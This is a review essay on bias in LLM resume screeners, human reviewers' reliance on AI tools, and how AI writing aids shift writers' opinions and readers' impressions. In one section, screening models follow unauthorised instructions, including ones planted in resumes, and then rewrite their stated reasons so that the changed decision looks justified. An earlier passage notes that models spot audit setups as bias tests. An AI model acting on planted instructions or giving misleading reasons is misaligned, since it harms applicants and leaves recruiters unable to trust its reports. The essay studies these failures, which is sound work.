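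Published audits disagree about how biased AI screening is. Roy and colleagues summarise two that found clear differences. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) reported racial and gender disparities. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An and colleagues, 2025) found that several models scored female names higher and Black male names lower when qualifications were comparable.

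Roy and colleagues report little or no name bias, which is a fair description of three of the four models they tested but not of Nemotron-3-Ultra. None of the models showed statistically significant differences between Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes and other surnames. The researchers also compared first names associated with men and women from five racial and ethnic groups. Three models showed no significant differences, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29. For example, its median score for the same orthopaedic surgeon's resume was 78 with Hispanic male names and 85 with South Asian female names.

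The choice of model probably explains much of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues found that none of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 percentage points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues attribute the change to how developers now shape models' behaviour after the initial training on text. That is plausible, but they tested only one older model, so the study can't show that other models from 2023 had the same bias.

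The audits also tested different kinds of software. Wilson and Caliskan studied retrieval systems, which typically turn each resume and job advert into a list of numbers and rank resumes by how close their numbers are to the advert's. Roy and colleagues asked chat models for a judgement. Developers may have trained a chat model to avoid discriminatory answers, but that training would not necessarily affect a retrieval system, which doesn't write answers.

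A model's judgments could also change with the form of answer it is asked to give. Vohra and Ravikiran describe a 2026 study by Lukk in which language models allocated charitable aid. The models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings, but did not find it. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests.

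Vohra and Ravikiran found that an audit is nearly useless if it compares applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. When they showed a model four identical applications under names from different racial groups, it ranked all four equal every time. It did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Such an audit would find no bias even in a model that discriminates between real applicants, whose resumes are never identical. They therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, which the models seldom identified as a test.

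The evidence is mixed on whether changing the prompt changes a model's results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit, describes an earlier hiring study in which models favoured White over Hispanic applicants, but the pattern varied with the prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions twice and saw no change in the results. Telling a model to be fair may not help much. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models favoured female applicants on Japanese resumes even when instructed to ignore name and gender.

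An and colleagues found bias and Roy and colleagues mostly didn't. Differences between the models are a likelier reason than answer format, since both teams used scores. Sample size may also have contributed. Roy and colleagues had 40 names for each combination of sex and ethnic group, too few to reliably detect a gap as small as those Gao and colleagues measured.

Small average gaps can also hide larger effects on individuals. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, changing the name changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Most of these changes cancelled out, which left an average gap of 3 percentage points. But an applicant who loses an interview because of her name isn't helped when someone else of the same race gets one because of theirs. Even the most consistent of the later models gave different answers to about 2% of pairs.

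Removing names almost eliminated the preference for women in the Japanese study, but *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites evidence from nine models that the prose of a resume can still reveal an applicant's identity. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) analysed nearly a million AI-written resume summaries and found that changing the applicant's name subtly changed how the summary framed their qualifications, which made later hiring decisions less stable. Removing the name only after the summary is written would not prevent this.

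### Planted text and stated reasons

Applicants can also plant instructions to the screener in their resumes, and language models differ widely in how often they follow them.

Recruiters may not catch such failures by reading the reasons a model gives for its decision. Roy and colleagues compared decisions with reasons in 2,191 cases where someone without the authority to change a decision tried to do so, for example by telling the model to shortlist an applicant who lacked a required qualification. The models complied in 93 cases, and each time a new problem appeared in their reasons. In one case, a model shortlisted an applicant it had previously rejected and changed its assessment to say that the applicant met the requirements, so someone who read only the explanation would have found nothing wrong.

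When the models kept their original decision, new problems appeared in 8 of 2,098 cases (0.4%). Roy and colleagues write that decisions and justifications "often diverge", but their figures support this only for decisions that someone had successfully manipulated.

The reasons a model gives can match its decision and still be wrong about the resume. Roy and colleagues removed required qualifications from resumes and asked the models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the removals, but MiniMax-M3 detected only 26%. A recruiter who reads that an applicant has the required database experience still has to check the resume.

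## What happens when recruiters work with a screener?

Many employers guard against a screener's mistakes by having a person review its output. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey by the website Resume Builder in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Whether human review protects applicants depends on what reviewers do when the tool is wrong or biased.

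### Following a biased tool

Wilson and colleagues tested how people respond to a racially biased screener. Their 528 participants completed 1,526 usable shortlisting tasks for 16 occupations. Half the occupations paid about $110,000 to $135,000 a year, and half paid about $30,000 to $35,000. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read five resumes and choose three people to interview. Two resumes belonged to White men and two to men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth belonged to an unqualified applicant and served as an attention check. Names and memberships of student and heritage societies indicated each man's race.

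There were three places and two pairs of qualified applicants, so one group had to get two places. The researchers measured how often the White pair did. Every participant did the first task without advice and the other three with a simulated AI tool that recommended some of the applicants. In one of those three tasks, the tool favoured neither group. In another, it had a moderate preference, based on how three real language models had ranked such resumes or on the reverse of that ranking. In the third, it had a severe preference and recommended both members of one group and neither member of the other.

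The table shows how often White applicants got two of the three places.

| Tool's recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| No racial preference | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured White applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favoured White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favoured the other group | 9% | 14% |

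Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. With biased advice, they chose more candidates from the group the tool favoured, whether or not the bias matched common stereotypes. When the bias was moderate, their choices did not differ significantly from the tool's recommendations. The paper's headline figure of 90% is the share of tasks in which the favoured group got two of the three places, not the share of recommendations that people accepted.

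A low opinion of the tool only partly protected participants from its influence. For well-paid jobs, participants who rated the recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White applicants when the tool severely favoured the other group. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when a severe bias matched stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people may recognise a familiar bias more easily than an unfamiliar one. These comparisons were exploratory, and participants rated the tool only after using it.

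Some participants took an implicit association test before the shortlisting tasks and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words or pictures that suggest high or low status, and some employers use such tests in bias training. Choices that went against stereotypes were up to 13 percentage points more common among those who took it first. The paper presents taking the test first as a way to make people more resilient to biased AI, but the evidence is thin. The order of the tasks had a significant effect that depended on the status of the job, but no follow-up comparison between individual groups was significant. The paper also doesn't report that the effect depended on what the tool recommended. The test may have made people think about race in general without helping them resist the tool.

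The experiment is also weak evidence that a screener can lead people to hire worse applicants. The researchers picked four work histories that earlier raters had judged about equally strong, so someone who couldn't separate the applicants could follow the recommendation without choosing a weaker one. The tool never recommended the unqualified applicant, so the experiment can't show what people do when the tool recommends a weaker applicant over a stronger one.

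Participants also had little chance to notice the bias. If an unbiased tool picked two of the four qualified applicants at random, both would come from the same group a third of the time. A single list with two White recommendations is therefore weak evidence of discrimination, although a hundred such lists would be overwhelming. The bias still harms applicants, because a group that loses every close contest will lose many jobs. In an earlier experiment with German and Turkish applicants, cited by Wilson and colleagues, people relied less on biased recommendations once they noticed the bias.

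The participants were American adults from an online research platform, not recruiters. They earned a flat $8.65 and most commonly described their hiring experience as "a small amount". The researchers excluded the 15% of original tasks in which participants chose the unqualified applicant. Professionals might read more carefully, although more hiring experience made no noticeable difference to participants' choices.

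### When the tool recommends the worse applicant

In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) used resumes that differed in suitability instead of matched ones. They gave 694 professionals who screen job applications a job advert and two fictitious resumes, one suitable and one unsuitable. Some participants saw no recommendation. Others saw one they believed came from an algorithm or a human expert, which either fitted the resumes or contradicted them.

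The professionals said they trusted the human expert more than the algorithm. But when the algorithm's recommendation was wrong, they favoured the unsuitable resume over the suitable one, which Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux had not expected. This shows that people with relevant experience can follow a tool against the evidence, even when they say they trust a person more. Extraversion, neuroticism and self-confidence were also linked to how the professionals used the algorithm's recommendations.

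Asking recruiters to choose between two resumes is a limited test because it gives them no chance to learn how often the tool is wrong. A recruiter might reasonably assume that the tool's makers had tested it and that it had detected something she missed.

### Why a better tool might make a recruiter less careful

Recruiters who know that a tool is usually right have less reason to check it. In Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, this idea takes the form of a small mathematical model. An applicant is either good or bad, and the tool gives a score s between 0 and 1. A number a describes the tool's precision. At a = 1 the score is pure noise, and as a grows the scores of good applicants cluster near 1 and those of bad applicants near 0. If a share p of all applicants are good, the chance that an applicant with score s is good is

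P(good | s) = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can follow the score, or she can study the application at a cost C and learn the truth. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, so she studies the application only when the chance that following the score would be wrong is greater than C. A more precise tool produces more scores near 0 or 1, so she checks fewer applications and misses the tool's errors in the rest.

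Suppose half of all applicants are good and C is 0.2, so that checking costs a fifth of what a correct decision is worth. The model then gives these results:

| Tool's accuracy alone | Accuracy of recruiter and tool together |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 65% | 98.5% |
| 75% | 96.0% |
| 85% | 95.9% |
| 95% | 98.2% |
| 100% | 100% |

The joint accuracy of the recruiter and the screener falls and then rises again as the screener improves. The recruiter's behavior makes sense for her in this model because she values the time she saves more than avoiding the extra errors, but her employer and the applicants may weigh the two differently.

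The model depends heavily on the assumption that a recruiter who makes an effort is always right. That is why a tool no better than a coin toss gives perfect results in the first row: the recruiter ignores it and checks every application. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that real effort is imperfect and argues that the same tension would remain. But if careful reading makes a recruiter right only 72% of the time, extra effort can make her less accurate than a tool that is right 85% of the time, unless she can tell which of its recommendations are wrong. The same assumption produces his second theoretical result, that people who underrate an algorithm make better decisions, because in the model their unnecessary checking never leads them to reject good advice.

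### The experiment with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 freelance recruiters, each with at least a year's experience, who reviewed 44 job applications for a software engineering post. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test. The recruiters used details such as education to decide whether each applicant's maths was good enough for an interview, and he could check their decisions against the test scores. They earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

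He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One group had no AI, and the other three each had a tool that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate or essentially perfect. He told the recruiters how accurate their tool was. They judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with their tool, and learned after each of these twelve whether they had been right. The main results come from the last 32 applications, which the recruiters judged without feedback. These results exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

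The accuracy and time figures below add each tool's estimated effect to the average for recruiters without AI.

| Recruiters' tool | Tool alone | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| "Bad AI" | 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| "Good AI" | 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect prediction | about 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

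According to the paper's abstract, recruiters with the better of the two imperfect tools were less accurate than those with the worse one. The share of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The difference was clearer only on a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, so that a confident mistake scores 1 and a hesitant one scores 5. The group with the worse (75%) tool scored about 0.2 points higher on this scale (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). Part of that advantage could come from being less sure of wrong decisions rather than from making fewer of them.

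Popular accounts have made the result sound much stronger. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in his book *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI became "lazy, careless, and less skilled" and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. The tables don't support the comparison with recruiters who had no AI, since the group with the 85% tool was 2.1 points more accurate than they were, although that difference was not statistically significant either. Mollick also says that the group with the better tool did not improve over time while the group with the weaker tool did, but neither tool's benefit changed much between the first and second halves of the last 32 applications.

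The finding about time is more solid, but "falling asleep" doesn't describe it well. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no tool, while those with the 75% tool spent ten seconds longer. The groups did not differ significantly on the study's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application.

In Collins's comparison, recruiters with the 75% tool did about as well as the tool would have done alone, while those with the 85% tool did more than ten points worse than theirs would have. He concludes that the second group should have followed the tool more and that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

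According to the published figures, in every 100 decisions by the second group, the tool was wrong on 15 and the recruiters departed from it on 26. Since they got about 74 right, they must have corrected around 8 of the tool's errors and rejected around 18 of its correct recommendations. By the same calculation, recruiters with the 75% tool would have had to correct about 24 of its 25 errors, which is suspicious because people without AI got only 72% of all decisions right. Either these recruiters were remarkably good at spotting the tool's mistakes, or one of the published figures is imprecise.

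Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy between the two groups would replicate. He points to the borderline p-value and to the instructions, which differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. Recruiters read that the better tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the other had performed "well" and made "some", so it is unclear which words or numbers, if any, affected their behaviour.

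The 75% tool seemed to help more experienced recruiters more than less experienced ones, raising their accuracy by 3.1 points compared with 0.4. The perfect tool seemed to help them less, raising their accuracy by 10.9 points compared with 16.8, because they rejected more of its recommendations. Dell'Acqua takes this as a sign that experts add more to an imperfect tool. The pattern fits that explanation, but the subgroups were small and he reports no test of whether they differed from each other.

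Removing the recruiters would have worked in this experiment because the tool's accuracy was known and the task was only to predict a maths score. An employer seldom has a tested measure of a screener's accuracy on its own applicants, and it usually wants more from a new hire than one measurable skill. Collins's conclusion is therefore much harder to apply to an untested screener.

### Recruiters who could search for themselves

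In ordinary recruitment work, people sometimes make a tool's output more balanced. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an AI tool suggested 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through the suggestions or skip them, and could also search the database themselves. They usually contacted 15 to 25 people about each job.

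The researchers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so that 1 means parity and lower numbers mean that women were underrepresented.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI tool's top suggestions, with no human review | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the suggestions | 0.85 |
| - those they took from the tool's list | 0.79 |
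| - those they then found by searching | 0.88 |

Recruiters who checked the tool's list chose a more balanced group from it than the tool would have contacted by itself. They then found an even more balanced group through their own searches. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination of recruiters and AI is "more than the sum of its parts", because it also came closer to parity than recruiters working without the suggestions.

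That last comparison is the weakest part of the study. The paper's text gives the gap as 0.063, but the averages in its table differ by only 0.041. Recruiters also decided when to consult the tool, often based on the industry or how hard the job looked. The tool's top suggestions scored 0.71 on the vacancies where recruiters looked at them, and the overall average of 0.70 implies roughly 0.68 on the others. So the two sets of vacancies probably differed to begin with, which could account for much of the gap.

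The ratio also compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, whether or not they suited the job. A portal with many vacancies for electricians would score below 1 even if its recruiters treated every qualified woman fairly. The study doesn't show whether the recruiters chose better candidates either, because Jobindex doesn't learn who gets hired. The share of contacted people who responded positively was very slightly higher when the list was more balanced, which gives no sign that balance had a downside.

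Still, these recruiters moved away from their tool's preference, while participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues moved towards their tool's. Several differences between the settings could explain this. The Jobindex recruiters were professionals choosing from a long list, while the participants in the experiment were volunteers who had four minutes to choose three people from five. The Jobindex candidates were not matched in quality, so recruiters could spot poor suggestions. They could also find people whom the tool had left out. The search results hid names, photos and gender, so recruiters may have corrected some of the imbalance just by rejecting bad matches.

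Human review can make selection less balanced. Kaya and Bogers describe a 2019 study by Peng and colleagues in which people chose from lists with equal numbers of men and women. The balanced lists reduced gender bias in some professions, but in others the reviewers' own preferences brought it back.

### Recruiters' sense of control

A recruiter who rarely checks a tool can still feel that she makes the decisions. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals who used generative AI. Most said that they alone decided whom to hire and that AI handled only low-level tasks, but their descriptions of their work often suggested otherwise. One said she could "almost blindly" move forward the 15% of applicants that an AI agent had approved, but still felt in control because she had instructed the agent and was responsible for the result.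 Another saw no need to double-check the applicants her screening tool had filtered out.

AI also shaped decisions before anyone looked at an applicant. Recruiters used it to work out what a job required, write interview questions and draw up scoring sheets. Later they used it to summarise interviews for the hiring manager. One recruiter said full transcripts were available but people very rarely read them. A director of recruitment described a scoring sheet whose seventh item, added by AI, didn't belong there. His staff didn't notice it and ranked candidates inappropriately as a result.

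In such cases, the person who makes the final choice may be reviewing the applicants carefully but against the wrong criteria. Comparing her decisions with the tool's recommendations would not reveal the error, because both are based on the same criteria.

Some of the recruiters used AI only because managers had set targets for its use or colleagues who used it were filling jobs faster. Several also worried about losing skills. A recruiter with one year's experience said she was trying to become more independent of ChatGPT in case she lost access to it. Another used AI to write screening questions about technologies she didn't understand, and said she would have learned more from proper training. A recruiter who doesn't understand a technology can't easily recognise a bad question or a wrong answer about it.

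Surati and colleagues did not observe the recruiters at work or measure how often the AI was wrong. Their sample was small and came mostly from 560 people they contacted on LinkedIn, so the interviews can't show how common these habits are. Leaving output unchecked can also be reasonable if someone has tested the tool on similar applicants. But the interviews do show that a recruiter's claim to have the final say is poor evidence that she reviews the tool's output.

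### When review corrects errors and when it passes them on

A reviewer can correct only the mistakes she sees. Suppose 400 people apply for several jobs and 60 of them would do the work well. A screener passes 40 applicants, 30 of whom are good. A perfect reviewer of those 40 resumes will remove the 10 poor applicants, but she will not find the other 30 good ones among the 360 whose resumes nobody opens. The Jobindex recruiters also searched the database, so they could recover some of the people their tool had missed.

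A reviewer also needs to have information the tool lacks, or at least to make different mistakes. The AI interviews that Aka and colleagues tested, for example, gave recruiters new information about each applicant. Dell'Acqua's recruiters received a recommendation and a few details about a stranger's background, and had little of their own to add.

Even people who know the job well can make things worse by overruling a tool. In Hoffman, Kahn and Li's study, managers who overruled hiring tests hired people who stayed for less time. In the study by Awuah and colleagues, the gain from GPT-4's grades disappeared when human graders could overrule them. Both results are averages, so some individual decisions to overrule the tool may still have been right.

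Reviewers are most likely to correct a mistake when it is visible in a single application, such as a missing licence, and they have time to look for it. The result from Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux shows that even then they may not correct it. Racial bias in choosing between similar applicants is much harder to catch this way, because each decision looks reasonable and the pattern appears only across many vacancies. A recruiter who handles one vacancy at a time will usually pass the bias on without knowing it.

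How often reviewers overrule a screener is, by itself, weak evidence of whether they are correcting its mistakes. Reviewers who almost never overrule it may have an excellent screener or may not be reading the resumes, and those who often do may be careful or overconfident. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, most of the changes to the 85% tool's recommendations were for the worse. He could tell only because he had the applicants' maths scores, and employers have nothing comparable for the people they reject.

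## Do writing aids change what writers say and think?

In experiments, writing aids changed what people wrote and, to a smaller extent, the opinions they reported soon afterwards. They also changed what readers concluded about the writer. People who use a writing aid are judging sentences that will go out under their own name, often before they have worked out what they want to say, whereas a recruiter who checks a screener's ranking is judging other people's applications.

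### How a suggestion gets into a text

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just written a short post about whether social media is good for society. The participants had used a completion tool that suggested more text whenever they stopped typing for about two seconds. In the interview, each participant watched a replay of their session and described what they had been thinking. The researchers had set the tool to favour one side of the question, but didn't tell participants until after the interview.

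The researchers use these accounts to describe a three-step process they call "reactive writing". First, the suggestion captures the writer's attention because it appears when she pauses to work out what to say next. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

Next, the writer decides whether she agrees with the suggestion, which is an easier test to pass than whether it is what she wanted to say. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Finally, she makes the text her own by shortening it or adding an example from her life, but she usually keeps its main idea.

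Even a rejected suggestion can influence the text. Two participants who disagreed with the tool's arguments wrote replies to them, so they were still writing about topics the tool had introduced. Participants generally felt in control because they could refuse or change anything.

Bhat and colleagues then analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment, which Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. The odds that a topic appeared in someone's post were about four times as high if they had seen at least one suggestion about it. In the words people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

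Part of the link between a tool's suggestions and what people write probably arises because writers influence the suggestions. A completion tool continues from what the writer has typed, so someone who starts writing about bullying will get suggestions about bullying. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence that suggestions influence writers. People given suggestions critical of social media wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those given favourable suggestions wrote more about global connections.

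### From the text to the writer's opinion

In the experiment that produced these logs, Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, a third had a tool based on GPT-3 whose output favoured social media, and a third had one whose output was against it. Other people then judged the opinion each sentence expressed.

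People with the favourable tool were twice as likely as those without a tool to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical tool were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable tool said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those without a tool. The tools shifted the opinions in the posts by about half a standard deviation and those in the survey by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

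Some people may have accepted sentences they didn't quite believe. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of predictive text, warns that paid participants have less reason than real users to check that a suggestion says what they mean. People who finished quickly wrote posts closer to the tool's view. But the effect was about a third of a standard deviation even among those who took four to six minutes, and most participants typed the majority of their sentences themselves.

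Few people noticed that the tool was one-sided. Of those who already agreed with its slant, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. These groups are approximate because the researchers asked people about their prior beliefs only after the task, and the tool had slightly affected those answers too.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested other topics in a larger project, published in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some had a tool that favoured testing, and some read a list of the tool's arguments before writing without it. On a five-point scale, the opinions of people who used the tool were almost half a point closer to its position than those of people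 who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of tool users who accepted none of the tool's suggested words. This comparison is weaker because people chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none may have differed from the control group to begin with. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagree with a tool tend to accept fewer of its suggestions, so any such difference would probably have made the shift look smaller.

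In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who used a biased tool shifted towards its position, while the opinions of those who wrote alone did not. Warning people about the bias before they wrote or telling them immediately afterwards did not reduce the shift. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

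Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the cause. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, or infer their opinions from it. The tool's arguments may also just be fresh in their minds, in which case the effect could fade quickly.

Neither team has shown that the shift outlasts the session. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reported that the Jakesch team had found a similar effect on a second topic and was looking into how long it lasted. Three years later, Dolan lists the same question as open. Mor Naaman, who worked on both projects, told Science News that changing an election result might take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. For that to happen, the shift would have to last until polling day and change votes, and the experiments measured neither.

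### What readers conclude about the writer

The tools in those experiments were told to argue for one side. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary chatbots that were supposed to express the writer's own view. Across three studies, 2,939 writers in the UK wrote political paragraphs with and without AI. In two of the studies, 11,091 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

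In the main study, 1,501 writers each considered three proposals, such as making Covid vaccination compulsory. For each, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the list or the writer's own paragraph. Writers could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time, and most changes were small. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI's version to their own. About half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better.

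An average of ten readers then rated each paragraph on 29 characteristics of the text and its writer. The table compares some of the changes with how willing writers were to accept them, on a scale where 50 is neutral.

| Readers' impression | Change with AI (points out of 100) | Writers' acceptance (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
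| More extreme in opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Readers also thought that the AI-assisted writers were more confident, friendlier, more optimistic and less angry. When writers used AI, the odds that a reader placed them in a higher category were 5.3 times as high for education and 4.4 times as high for income. Readers were also much more likely to take them for native English speakers.

The changes were largest when the AI had only a rating or a list of reasons to work from. Across the 20 characteristics, each rated from 0 to 100, they averaged about ten points in those cases, six when the AI had the writer's full paragraph and was told to improve it, and about five when it was told to rewrite the paragraph.

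Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with the writers' descriptions of themselves and found that AI had made the impressions less accurate. AI could also make an impression more accurate. For example, someone with strong views who writes vaguely may come across as more moderate than she is, and a chatbot could correct that.

People preferred text that misrepresented them in ways they said they disliked. To test whether this was because they were unaware of the risk, the researchers showed some of another 669 writers a pop-up warning before they edited and again before they chose. Depending on the group, it said that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, that it makes writing clearer, or both. None of the warnings changed how often writers edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it.

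Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. The test suggests that writers weren't just unaware that distortion could happen. But a general warning doesn't show a writer how her own paragraph has changed, and she may not notice that it sounds more extreme than she is. Showing writers how readers had judged their two paragraphs would better test whether they knowingly accept the distortion.

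### Trust and persuasion

The team then tested whether these impressions affected what readers did, using 8,798 new readers. In one study, 802 people played a game in which they received 20 pence per round and could send some of it to the writer of a paragraph. The researchers told them that the writer would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. Readers sent an average of 1.56 pence more for an AI-assisted paragraph than for one the writer had written alone. The game doesn't show whether the writers deserved the extra trust, because the researchers, not the writers, set the returns in advance.

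In the other study, 7,996 people gave their opinions before and after reading paragraphs. AI-assisted paragraphs moved their opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human-written ones did. Labelling text as AI-written may not prevent this. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* compared messages about four public policies, with an AI label, a human label or no label, and found that the AI label did not make them less persuasive.

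The advantage of AI-assisted writers in both studies came mostly from paragraphs where AI had changed readers' impressions a lot. For those paragraphs, they received 2.49 pence more and moved opinions 2.87 points further. Where AI had changed impressions little, they received only 0.58 pence more and were not significantly more persuasive.

Röttger and colleagues attribute the effects to distortion rather than to AI assistance itself. But their measure of distortion includes how much clearer and more informative the text became, and AI changed impressions most when the original writing was weak. Readers may have trusted and agreed with these paragraphs more because AI had turned poor writing into good writing.

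### An attempt to reduce the distortion

In a study with 769 writers who supplied lists of reasons, the researchers also tried to stop AI from making writers seem more extreme. Instructing the chatbot to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the effect.

They then trained two models on readers' ratings from the main study. One predicted what position readers would see in an AI-written paragraph. The other used the writer's list of reasons to predict what position they would see in a paragraph she wrote herself. The chatbot produced several candidate paragraphs, and the system chose one by comparing the two predictions. If p is the predicted position of the AI's paragraph and q that of the writer's own, both on a scale where 50 is neutral, the difference in extremity is

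δ = |p − 50| − |q − 50|

The system chose the candidate with the smallest value of w × |δ|. The weight w was 0.688 if the candidate seemed more extreme than the writer and 0.448 otherwise, because more writers objected to seeming more extreme than to seeming more moderate.

Suppose the writer's own paragraph would come across as a 70, and the chatbot offers candidates at 85, 74 and 62. The formula gives these values of 10.3, 2.8 and 3.6, and the system picks the second because its value is lowest. The formula compares only the strength of opinions, so a paragraph at 30, equally strong but on the opposite side, would get a perfect value of zero. This probably matters little in practice, since the chatbot was working from the writer's own reasons.

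This method reduced the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers also preferred the AI's paragraph to their own less often, in 48.8% of cases instead of 58.9%, and the selected paragraphs did less to make writers seem clear, confident and knowledgeable. Readers who see a writer as extreme also tend to see her as confident and clear, so selecting against extremity weakened those impressions too.

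Röttger and colleagues suggest that developers will have little incentive to offer less distorting tools unless someone resolves this trade-off. Their experiment doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable, because the system selected paragraphs only for how extreme they seemed. A system that also rewarded clarity might keep more of what writers liked.

### Do writers start to sound alike?

If many people use similar models, their texts may become more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people from India and 58 from the United States to write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email a boss requesting two weeks' leave. About half of them received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

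Indian participants wrote more like Americans when they had the suggestions. They mentioned more Western things, and they described their own food and festivals more as a Western outsider might. The tool made both Indians and Americans more productive, but helped the Americans more. Each of the study's four groups had only 24 to 36 people, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

Röttger and colleagues found a similar effect on readers, who rated AI-assisted paragraphs more alike than human-written ones on 22 of the 29 characteristics. AI raised the apparent confidence of writers who had seemed among the least confident by about 18 points, compared with about 3 points for those who had seemed among the most confident. Some of that difference may be chance, because a paragraph rated unusually low by about ten readers will tend to look better in any second comparison.

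Writers can benefit from sounding more like one another. Someone who speaks English as a second language may be glad that readers no longer notice, and the writing of weaker writers seems to improve the most. But readers lose information about the writer. For example, an employer can no longer judge as well from a cover letter how well the applicant writes.

### Speed, quality and skill

Completion tools save less time than you would expect from the amount of text they supply. In sessions that Bhat and colleagues analysed, people with a tool took an average of about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner on average, or about 10% sooner for the median writer. Reading the suggestions used up much of the time saved on typing.

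Tools that write a whole draft can save much more time. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 professionals writing tasks from their own occupations. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and evaluators rated their work about 18% higher. Readers in Röttger and colleagues' study also found AI-assisted text clearer and more informative, but such ratings don't show whether its facts are right.

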